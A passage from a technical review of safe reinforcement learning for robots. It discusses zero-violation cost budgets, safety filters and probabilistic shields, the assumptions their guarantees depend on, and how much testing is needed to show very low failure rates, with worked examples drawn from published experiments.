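On the goal tasks, a safety probability of 0.68 means that about six episodes in a batch of 20 contain a violation, so rare violations do not explain the results there. The cost signal is instead sparse within each episode, because a hazard produces a cost only once the robot touches it, and the robot gets no warning as it approaches. Wagner and colleagues give this sparsity and noise in the gradient estimates as reasons why every method fell short on the harder tasks. They also report that SB-TRPO was still improving when they trained it for more than twice as long on a button-pressing task, so its results at 20 million steps may not be the best it can achieve.

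### Learning from near misses

One remedy is to use a graded cost that rises as the robot approaches danger, so that every close pass provides information, even if it ends safely. *COP-Q* (2026) provides some evidence that this matters, though it is not a general test of graded against binary costs. When the safety signal was reduced to a yes or no, the paper's algorithm lost its advantage over a simpler baseline, and its training became unstable on the hopper and the humanoid. The paper attributes this to a calculation, peculiar to the algorithm, that breaks down when several networks give nearly identical estimates of safety.

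If a graded cost is positive anywhere within a metre of a hazard, a budget of zero bans the robot from that whole area, which may leave no route to the goal. To avoid this, a designer would have to use the graded signal for learning and keep the binary one for the constraint. Someone also has to write the graded signal. Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided measures such as a car's distance from the edge of the road, because these depend on expert knowledge of each task and can be hard to define for complex tasks.

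Hazra and colleagues' algorithm gives the policy a small incentive to keep its average cost below the limit, and the incentive fades as the cost falls further below it. At $d = 0$ the incentive cannot help, because the average cost cannot be negative.

A warning can also be learned instead of handwritten. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grid world to show why this might help. An agent must cross an island without stepping into the water, which brings a penalty and ends the episode. After a few early accidents, an ordinary learning agent rated every square as dangerous and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When Mani and colleagues told the agent how far it was from the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal.

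Real robots rarely have that information, so the method trains a network to predict it. After each episode, the method labels every state with the number of steps that remained before something unsafe happened, so one violation provides training data for every state that led up to it. The network learns to predict this number as a set of probabilities, which are added to the policy's input. In the reported experiments, the method led to fewer violations and better task performance during training on several robot tasks, though the driving and navigation tasks used budgets of 1 and 10.

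The strongest evidence at a target of zero comes from Zhang and colleagues. Their method trains a network to predict the future cost of an action and penalises the policy during training whenever the prediction is above 0.1. It then adjusts each proposed action up to 20 times to lower the prediction. On the ant's speed-limit task, 0.63% of steps were unsafe, compared with 27% for the Lagrangian method. When a robot arm had to push a cube past an obstacle, the figures were 0.17% and 6.3%. On the pole-balancing task, the average was zero to two decimal places.

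The method needed both the training penalty and the nudges. On the speed-limit task, the penalty alone left 5% of steps unsafe, and the nudges alone left 39%. Using both was a large improvement over an ordinary Lagrangian method, but 0.17% of steps were still unsafe, and in traffic 0.85% were.

A learned cost model may miss a cost that is absent from its training data. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a two-action example with a zero budget. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The cost model's training data contains no example of the unsafe action, so the model predicts zero cost for both, and the policy picks the unsafe one. The real cost then raises the penalty at every update, but this has no effect because the policy multiplies the penalty by a predicted cost of zero.

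Other researchers try to learn more from each accident. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses recordings in which an expert has marked whole episodes as safe or unsafe, and divides the label of each unsafe episode among its steps. If the shares add up to the original label, the best policy stays the same and the network gets more information at each step. *TraCeS* (2025) also uses labels on whole episodes to learn how much each step is to blame. Neither approach helps if the recordings contain no unsafe episode. For that case, *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives the learner a description of the safety rule in ordinary language, so someone must be able to describe the accidents in advance.

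Researchers can also make accidents more frequent in a simulator. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used adversarial simulated surroundings to make the robot fail more often, then corrected the results for how unlikely those surroundings were. They estimated the probability of rare failures with orders of magnitude fewer samples than standard methods. They wanted to measure a policy's failures rather than train a better policy, but the same episodes could supply the missing violations if the simulator's accidents resemble real ones.

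Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate while the robot is working. They do not claim that training alone can close the gap.

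## Methods that block unsafe actions

A designer can add a safety filter instead of setting a cost budget. The filter replaces unsafe actions to keep the robot in states from which it can always stay safe. If the filter works as designed, there are no violations.

### One control step with a filter

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a simple version called the Simplex filter. At each step, the policy proposes an action, and the filter uses a model of the robot's motion to predict the next state. If that state is in the safe set, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes a backup controller's action, such as braking. The name comes from an older design that, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), paired a high-performance controller with a verified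 baseline controller.

The filter's safe set has to exclude states from which nothing can prevent a later failure, as well as states that already break a rule. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that an action that looks harmless now can make a later failure unavoidable. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call the state that results from such an action unrecoverable.

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall and can brake at $b = 2$ metres per second squared. At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so its safe set consists of all the states in which its distance $x$ from the wall satisfies

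$$x \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 2 metres per second, the robot needs one metre to stop. If it is 0.9 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not touched the wall yet but can no longer stop in time.

Now suppose the filter runs every 0.1 seconds and the policy always proposes to accelerate by 1 metre per second squared.

| Moment | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
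|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.50 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| After accelerating once | 1.295 | 2.1 | 1.10 |
| Prediction if it accelerates again | 1.08 | 2.2 | 1.21 |
| After braking instead | 1.095 | 1.9 | 0.90 |

The filter allows the first proposed action. It blocks the second because the robot would then be unable to stop before hitting the wall, even though it would still be more than a metre away.

A Simplex filter brakes at full strength here. Other filters make the smallest change that keeps the robot in the safe set, in this case braking at about 0.16 metres per second squared. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a common method of this kind, the control barrier function, which limits how quickly a system may approach unsafe states.

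### What a perfect filter guarantees

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter can make a robot safer without reducing its performance, although many researchers have assumed a tradeoff. The paper defines $\Omega^*$ as the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every next state it could lead to is in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe.

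The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and that rewards are bounded. Three results follow:

- The robot never leaves $\Omega^*$, even early in training when its policy is close to random.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this type also converges with the filter in place.
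- A policy that is close to optimal with the filter is equally close to the best policy that never fails.

The first result follows almost directly from the definition of the filter. The third takes more work, but the central idea is short. Whatever the policy proposes, the filter outputs a safe action, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action:

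$$\max_{a}\; \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\} \;=\; \max_{a \text{ safe}}\; \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. A zero budget imposes the same requirement, as Oh and colleagues note, but with this method the policy no longer has to learn from its own violations.

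"Every next state it could possibly lead to" is a demanding condition. If gusts of any strength were possible, however improbable, a drone near a wall might have no safe state, in which case $\Omega^*$ would be empty and the theorem would not apply. Engineers therefore have to assume a maximum gust strength, and the theorem gives no information about how often the wind exceeds it.

### Zero violations in Safety-Gymnasium

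Oh and colleagues tested filters on Safety-Gymnasium's car in two tasks. In one, the car drives past four pillars to a goal, and in the other it follows a circle as fast as it can inside a square wall. The goal, pillars and walls stay in the same place in every episode, so these tasks are easier than the reshuffled, cluttered arenas where training with a zero budget did badly.

Nobody can compute $\Omega^*$ exactly for these tasks. Exact methods work for up to about six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations have 40 in one task and 72 in the other. Oh and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state is, along with a fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe. They built two filters from these:

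- The value-based filter trusts the network's estimate and switches to the fallback when the estimate is too low.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and lets the action through only if the car comes to a safe stop.

Each policy was trained five times, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The rollout-based filter had no violations in any run. The value-based filter had some, though fewer than CPO or a standard algorithm without a filter. Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. These runs were far too short for CPO, whose reward on the goal task matched the others when it trained for longer.

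Oh and colleagues report steps rather than episodes. The ten runs with the rollout-based filter total 1.25 million steps, or about seven hours of driving if a step lasts 0.02 seconds.

The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), the fallback had already trained for 2 million steps in the simulator. It learned by trial and error where collisions become unavoidable, so it presumably collided many times. Those collisions are harmless in a simulator, but they would count as violations if a robot had to learn its fallback in a real building.

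The rollout-based filter also needed a simulator that predicts the car's motion correctly and the knowledge that a stationary car is safe. Stopping is safe in these arenas because nothing else moves. On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane may be in more danger than one that keeps going.

### Allowing a small probability of violation

When outcomes depend heavily on chance, requiring zero risk may leave a robot with no permitted actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposed a looser rule that blocks an action if its probability of causing a violation exceeds that of the safest option by more than a threshold. But a small extra risk at every step can add up to a large one over an episode.

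Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total instead. Their method gives the robot an allowance $p$, the highest permitted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It first calculates $\beta(s)$, an upper bound on the risk that remains in each state even if the robot acts as safely as possible. At each step, the robot divides its current allowance $q$ among the possible next states, subject to two rules:

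$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \;\le\; q(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

The average of the new allowances cannot exceed the old one, and no state can receive less than the risk that is unavoidable there.

Suppose a robot has a risk allowance of 1% and is considering a shortcut. The shortcut has a 10% chance of leading onto ice, where the unavoidable risk is 5%, and otherwise leads onto firm ground with no risk. It therefore carries a 0.5% risk, so the shield permits it. If the unavoidable risk on the ice were 20%, the shortcut would carry a 2% risk, and the robot could take it at most half the time, provided the alternative was risk-free.

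Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy learned under these rules reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $p$, including during training. The method needs a finite number of states and the exact probabilities of every transition that affects safety. They tested it on six small tasks, two of which are versions of the same bridge crossing.

| Task | States | Longest episode (steps) | Training steps | Minimum episodes | Permitted probability |
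|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 25,000 | 625 | 0.001 |
| Colour bomb | 81 | 100 | 25,000 | 250 | 0.05 |
| Colour bomb, larger grid | 900 | 250 | 100,000 | 400 | 0.05 |
| Bridge crossing (two versions) | 400 | 600 | 200,000 | 333 | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man | About 100,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.01 |

The minimum number of episodes is based on every episode running to its full length. The unsafe states are bombs, lava and a ghost, except in media streaming, where the agent must not use a fast download setting too often. The shielded agent stayed within its limit in every task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show this with curves and do not give counts of violations, but the limits permit some, and at 1%, 500 games of Pac-Man could include about five.

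These limits are far above the rates in the standards. If an episode lasted 20 seconds, as in Safety Gym, a probability of 0.01 per episode would permit 1.8 episodes with a violation every hour, which is 180 million times the SIL 4 limit. Even the strictest limit in the table, 0.001, would permit one such episode about every five and a half hours.

The limits are settings for small experiments, and the theorem would also hold for a probability of $10^{-10}$, provided the starting state is that safe. It would be harder to build a model accurate enough for such a limit to be meaningful in practice. If a robot never slips off a certain bridge in the model, but a real robot slips once in a million crossings, then meeting a limit of $10^{-10}$ in the model is weak evidence about the risk on the real bridge.

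### When the robot has no model

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, remove the need for a model by training a neural network to predict cost. This weakens the guarantee to a limit on expected cost, like that of an ordinary budget, and the limit depends on the network's accuracy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns the transition probabilities during training, when some violations may be unavoidable. A robot may have to try an action that looks risky to discover that it is safe.

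Guaranteeing zero violations requires some prior knowledge of the system. In *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) consider a system that drifts in an unknown way when left alone. They prove that no controller can guarantee zero violations from a single measurement, even if the effects of its controls are known exactly. A very short history of recent states and actions makes a guarantee possible, provided it is known in advance which way each control pushes the system and roughly how hard (for example, that turning the wheel left turns a vehicle left).

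### Taking the filter away

A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to avoid danger, because the filter always does it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, try to solve this with an algorithm called S-3PO. During training, a filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The algorithm also calculates an "imaginary cost", which measures how much less safe the robot would have been if its original action had gone through:

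$$\Delta\phi_t = \phi\big(f(s_t,a_t)\big) - \phi\big(f(s_t,a_t^*)\big)$$

Here $f$ predicts the next state, $a_t$ is the proposed action and $a_t^*$ is the replacement. The function $\phi$, unrelated to the perfect filter above, is a safety index that rises as the robot gets closer to danger. S-3PO trains the policy to keep the largest imaginary cost in an episode at or below zero. A policy that achieves this in every possible episode never needs the filter. But the training controls only the average of this largest cost over episodes, and Sun and colleagues leave the gap between the average and individual episodes to future work.

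This method is state-wise, so its constraint applies to every state the robot visits rather than to the total cost. It needs an exact simulator only during training. The filter's guarantee also assumes that time steps are vanishingly short, the robot can produce whatever acceleration it needs, and only one obstacle is dangerously close at a time.

Sun and colleagues tested S-3PO on nine navigation tasks. For most robots, they did two runs of 6 million steps (at least 6,000 episodes) each. After each round of training, they tested the policy for 10,000 steps with the filter off. The table gives the average cost per episode at the end. The last column shows results for TRPO, which ignores cost.

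| Task | S-3PO, filter on | S-3PO, filter off | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 1 hazard | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Point robot, 4 hazards | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Point robot, 1 pillar | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Point robot, 4 pillars | 0 | 0.011 | 0.41 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 0 | 0.015 | 3.16 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.0001 | 0.031 | 0.38 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
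| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Sun and colleagues also trained TRPO behind the same filter, without the imaginary cost, and then removed the filter. Compared with this baseline, S-3PO had a much lower average cost with four pillars (0.011 against 0.12) and eight pillars (0.015 against 0.69), but a higher one with eight hazards (0.17 against 0.09). Both methods had zero cost with one hazard or one pillar. A pillar adds 1 for each step of contact, so an average cost of 0.015 means that at most 1.5% of episodes contained a collision. The hazard figures cannot be converted this way because a hazard's cost depends on how far inside it the robot is.

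The tables in Sun and colleagues' paper contradict their claim of zero training violations. The two-legged walker had a higher cost with the filter on than with unprotected TRPO. One plausible reason is that the filter assumes the robot can produce any acceleration at any moment, which a walking robot cannot do. In the task with eight pillars, the cost was zero in the final round but averaged 0.0002 over all of training. If that average is per step, as in Safety Gym, it amounts to roughly 1,200 steps of contact in 6 million.

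### What a guarantee of zero depends on

A proof that a filter prevents all violations is a proof that it does so when certain assumptions hold. Call the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_k$. Violations can then occur only when at least one of them is false, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{some } A_i \text{ is false}) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{P}(A_i \text{ is false})$$

For example, suppose the robot driving at the wall is on a wet floor and can brake at only 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 2. When the filter first steps in, the robot is 1.295 metres from the wall and needs 1.38 metres to stop. The filter brakes at every step from then on, as designed, and the robot hits the wall at about half a metre per second. A sensor that overstates the distance to the wall by 20 centimetres would also cause a collision. So would starting an episode 0.9 metres from the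 wall at 2 metres per second, because that state is already outside the safe set.

Errors in the filter's own calculations can also let violations through. This happened with the value-based filter in Oh and colleagues' experiments because its network only approximates the safe set. *Physical AI* adds that a real filter needs up-to-date estimates of the robot's state, a correction the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails to find one.

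A target of $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour therefore limits how often false assumptions can cause a failure. If there are four assumptions and each gets an equal share of the target, each may cause a failure at most once in 400 million hours. An assumption can be false more often than that if the consequences are usually harmless. But if a sensor misses an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and the robot is heading for the obstacle in one case out of a hundred, the result is $10^{-6}$ failures per hour, a hundred times the SIL 4 limit.

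This calculation works for random faults, such as a sensor that occasionally drops a reading. A wrong value for the braking strength is a design mistake, and records of past component failures would not show how often it matters.

In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) added a shield to a simulated driving policy and proved that every action the policy carries out passes the shield's test, as long as a passing action exists. With the shield, the average collision rate across four driving tasks fell from 0.082 to 0.007. The test estimates risk from how close other vehicles are, so an action can pass and still end in a crash.

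### Is a filter easier to verify?

Even if all of this is true, defenders of filters can argue that a filter makes the problem smaller. A learned policy is a large network whose mistakes are hard to trace, whereas the rule for the wall is a single inequality that an engineer can check by hand. Engineers can also measure the quantities it assumes, such as braking strength and sensor error. According to Oh and colleagues, engineers need to compute a filter only once for any number of policies, as long as the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. A requirement to stay inside the safe set is also easier to reconcile with standards for safety software than a budget that permits some violations.

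The filters in these experiments are not always small. Oh and colleagues' fallback policy has the same network architecture as the task policy it protects. This is a serious objection to the value-based filter, because an engineer would have to verify one neural network to trust another. It matters much less for the rollout-based filter, which simulates the fallback's plan before relying on it. A poor fallback would make that filter block too many actions, but it would let a dangerous action through only if the simulation was wrong.

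Perception is harder to simplify. A filter needs the positions of obstacles, which the Safety-Gymnasium simulator supplies without error. A warehouse robot may need another learned network to recognise people in camera images. If that network misses someone, even a fully verified braking rule will not help.

A policy that rarely triggers its filter offers some protection against such errors, because fewer situations depend on the filter being right. When Sun and colleagues trained policies behind a filter with eight hazards present, it stepped in on about 34% of steps with ordinary TRPO and about 3% with S-3PO. But the S-3PO policy learned what is dangerous from the same filter and simulator. If the simulator has the braking strength wrong, the policy will probably drive too fast towards the wall in the same cases where the filter brakes too late.

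## How much testing a very low failure rate needs

A policy that completes 250 episodes without a violation might still have a violation rate of one in a hundred episodes. A run without violations only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of episodes.

### The rule of three

Suppose every episode has the same probability $p$ of containing a violation, whatever happened in the others. The chance that $n$ episodes in a row contain none is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject a value of $p$ if it would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

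$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the failure probability is therefore below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

The 95% means that a policy whose failure probability is above the limit would get through the test without a failure at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular policy is safe need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the policy was to be safe before the test.

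### What published evaluations can show

Wagner and colleagues took their scores from the last 50 episodes of each of five training runs. CPO had zero cost on Hopper Velocity, so the rule of three applies to its 250 episodes and gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on the violation probability. Tomilin and colleagues used 128 episodes for each of ten runs. If any method had finished all 1,280 without a violation, the limit would be about 0.23%, but none did, since the lowest average cost in their main results is 0.4.

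| Evaluation | Episodes | Limit on violation probability if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues, one run | 50 | 6% |
| Wagner and colleagues, five runs | 250 | 1.2% |
| Tomilin and colleagues, one run | 128 | 2.3% |
| Tomilin and colleagues, ten runs | 1,280 | 0.23% |

Each training run starts from a different random seed and produces a different policy. The pooled results therefore describe the training method, and anyone who wants to deploy one particular policy can judge it only by its own 50 or 128 episodes.

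The pooled limit is optimistic even as a description of the method. It holds for the average of the five policies that Wagner and colleagues tested, but a sixth run could produce a different result. If one run in ten produced a policy that always fails and the other nine produced perfect ones, five runs would all produce perfect policies 59% of the time. The 250 clean episodes would then give a limit of 1.2% for a method whose true average failure rate is 10%. If runs are counted as the trials, five perfect policies show only that fewer than 45% of runs go wrong. Ten perfect policies would lower that limit to 26%.

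The rule also assumes that $p$ stays constant. Wagner and colleagues updated the policy after every 20 episodes, so the last 50 episodes of a run come from at least three slightly different policies.

If an episode lasts 20 seconds, as in Safety Gym, 250 episodes amount to 83 minutes of operation. At the 1.2% limit, about two episodes an hour would still have a violation.

### From episodes to hours

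The same reasoning works for a rate per hour. If a system has $\lambda$ failures per hour on average, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3. Showing that a rate is below $10^{-8}$ per hour therefore takes about $3 \times 10^8$ hours without a failure.

| Limit per hour | Where it applies | Failure-free hours | One machine running continuously |
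|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| $10^{-6}$ | SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 years |
| $10^{-7}$ | SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| $10^{-8}$ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | Aviation, catastrophic | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A SIL 4 claim is still possible after one failure during the test, but it requires about 470 million hours of testing instead of 300 million.

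A developer also needs a system that fails considerably less often than the limit allows. A system that fails at exactly the permitted rate has only a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. For a 90% chance, the true failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit.

### Why operating the system is not enough

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed $10^{-9}$. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, so testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely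 allow more than ten copies.

Testing would still take too long if developers fixed each bug as it appeared and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight requirement. Finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years, because it would so rarely cause a failure.

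Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had run for 22 times the average time then expected between failures. After 130 failures, the multiple had risen to 70. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

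A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program, so earlier test results count for less after every repair. This is arguably a bigger problem for a learned policy, because retraining can change a robot's behavior in situations unrelated to the mistake being fixed.

The targets can still be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They object that nobody could confirm such a rate for complex software, even if the software achieved it.

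According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, even though another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate reliability that high.

The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND. They calculated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, which would take existing test fleets tens or hundreds of years.

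The rule of three explains the lower end of that range. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. Estimating the rate precisely takes many more miles than putting an upper bound on it. An estimate with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 deaths, or 10 billion miles at that rate, and showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers requires at least that much precision.

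### Evidence from before the test

These calculations assume the tester knows nothing about the system beforehand. A contributor to a system safety mailing list objected to this in December 2025, in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The contributor argued that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, so the useful question is how much test driving adds to the confidence developers already have. The contributor and several colleagues had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem on that basis.

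A simplified example shows how much this can save. Suppose that, after reviewing the design, engineers are 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault and never fails. They give the remaining 10% to one particular kind of fault, which would cause a failure once in a million hours. After $T$ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{no fault}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-T/1{,}000{,}000}}$$

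After 2.4 million hours, the engineers would be 99% sure that the system meets the SIL 4 limit. That is less than a hundredth of the 300 million hours required by the rule of three.

Most of the saving comes from assuming that a faulty system would fail fairly often. If the fault instead caused a failure once in 50 million hours, the system would still miss the SIL 4 limit, but reaching 99% would take 120 million hours of testing. The test provides little evidence about faults that are both serious and very rare, so the engineers' conclusion about them depends almost entirely on what they believed at the start.

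The contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini had also concluded that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level that engineers can confirm, but not by enough. For a railway interlock, the initial 90% might rest on decades of experience with similar equipment, but a newly trained policy has no such record. A safety filter could supply some of the missing confidence if engineers have checked its assumptions separately.

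### What fast simulation changes

Butler and Finelli considered testing faster than real time. They calculated that if a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a month, 16 days of testing would be enough. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, and they expected real-time software to use most of its computer's capacity, which leaves no room to run it faster. Someone also has to check whether each output was correct.

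Neither obstacle applies to a simulated robot. The policies in CRAX are small neural networks, a graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once, and the cost signal checks every step automatically. Tomilin and colleagues measured about a million steps per second in total on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor. Each of the point robot's steps lasts 0.008 seconds, so a second of computing covers about 8,000 seconds of simulated driving.

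| Robot and task | Steps per second | Length of a step | Time for 300,000 hours (SIL 1) | Time for 300 million hours (SIL 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | About 1 million | 0.008 s | 38 hours | 4.3 years |
| Ant, speed limit | About 1 million | 0.05 s | 6 hours | 250 days |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 340,000 | 0.015 s | 59 hours | 6.7 years |

The work divides easily between machines, so a hundred of these processors could finish the point robot's SIL 4 test in 16 days. Safety-Gymnasium reached at most 20,000 steps per second on the same hardware, and at that speed the test would take one machine about 214 years.

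Tomilin and colleagues do not state whether their measurement includes the time needed to run the policy. They report that a complete training run on another task, which included both running and training the policy, ran at 621,000 steps per second. At that speed, the point robot's test would take 6.9 years instead of 4.3. The uncertainty is less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the eight orders of magnitude between an hour and $10^8$ hours.

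Such a test would end almost immediately for most of the policies in the earlier sections, because violations were so common. Long simulations become useful once ordinary testing of a policy finds no violations.

### Making rare failures more common

A simulator can also save time by producing dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality. Importance sampling is the standard way to correct for this. The tester chooses situations from a distorted distribution $q$ instead of the real one, and gives each result a weight that undoes the distortion:

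$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the situation in test $i$, $P(x_i)$ is how often it occurs in reality, and $C_i$ is 1 if the robot failed and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the floor is wet in one episode out of 1,000. The robot crashes in 1% of episodes on a wet floor and never on a dry one, so its overall crash probability is $10^{-5}$. In a million ordinary episodes, a tester would see about ten crashes.

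Now suppose the tester makes the floor wet in half of all episodes. Each crash on a wet floor gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 2,000 episodes, about 1,000 have a wet floor and about ten end in a crash, which gives

$$\hat{p} = \frac{10 \times 0.002}{2{,}000} = 10^{-5}$$

The estimate is the same and about equally precise, with 500 times fewer episodes.

The method is less reliable when the tester misjudges which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the robot also crashes once in 50,000 episodes on a dry floor, which triples its true crash probability. The 1,000 dry episodes would have only about a 2% chance of including such a crash, so the tester would usually report a third of the real risk. If they did include one, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to around $10^{-3}$, which is far too high.

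Testers therefore need to know roughly which situations are dangerous, but a robot that almost never fails provides few examples. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind described an early solution in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. A policy fails often early in training, and they assumed that it later fails in similar situations, only less often. They used records from the whole of training to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting situation $x$ and the policy's stage of training. This required no extra test runs.

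To find a failure, they generated many starting situations and ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure probability, they used importance sampling and accepted each random starting situation $x$ with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is its predicted risk. They were ten times as likely to accept a start with a predicted risk of 1% as one with a risk of 0.01%. They proved that the square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct.

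They tested both methods on a simulated racing car that had to avoid the walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Reported speed-up |
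|---|---|---|---|
| Car, finding one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid, finding one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Car, estimating the probability | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid, estimating the probability | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

A typical humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. Training used fewer than 300,000 episodes in total, so a developer who ran as many episodes in testing as in training could have seen no falls and concluded that the humanoid never fell.

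Estimating the failure probability benefits much less than finding a failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion, not just one bad situation. Even so, if a 34-fold saving were possible for the point robot, its SIL 4 test would take about a month and a half on one processor instead of 4.3 years.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not work if the final policy fails in completely different ways from earlier versions. For example, a policy might learn to stop hitting walls and then fail only when two rare events coincide, a situation the earlier versions never survived long enough to encounter.

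Feng, Sun and colleagues applied a related idea to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and corrected the results for how rarely human drivers do so. To speed up the training, they removed uneventful driving from the data. Their tests, which included a real car on a track surrounded by simulated traffic, needed 1,000 to 100,000 times less driving than ordinary testing.

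These methods still depend on knowing how often each situation occurs. If the warehouse floor is wet in one episode in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the estimate in the example is ten times too low, however many episodes the tester runs.

### Whether simulated failures match real ones

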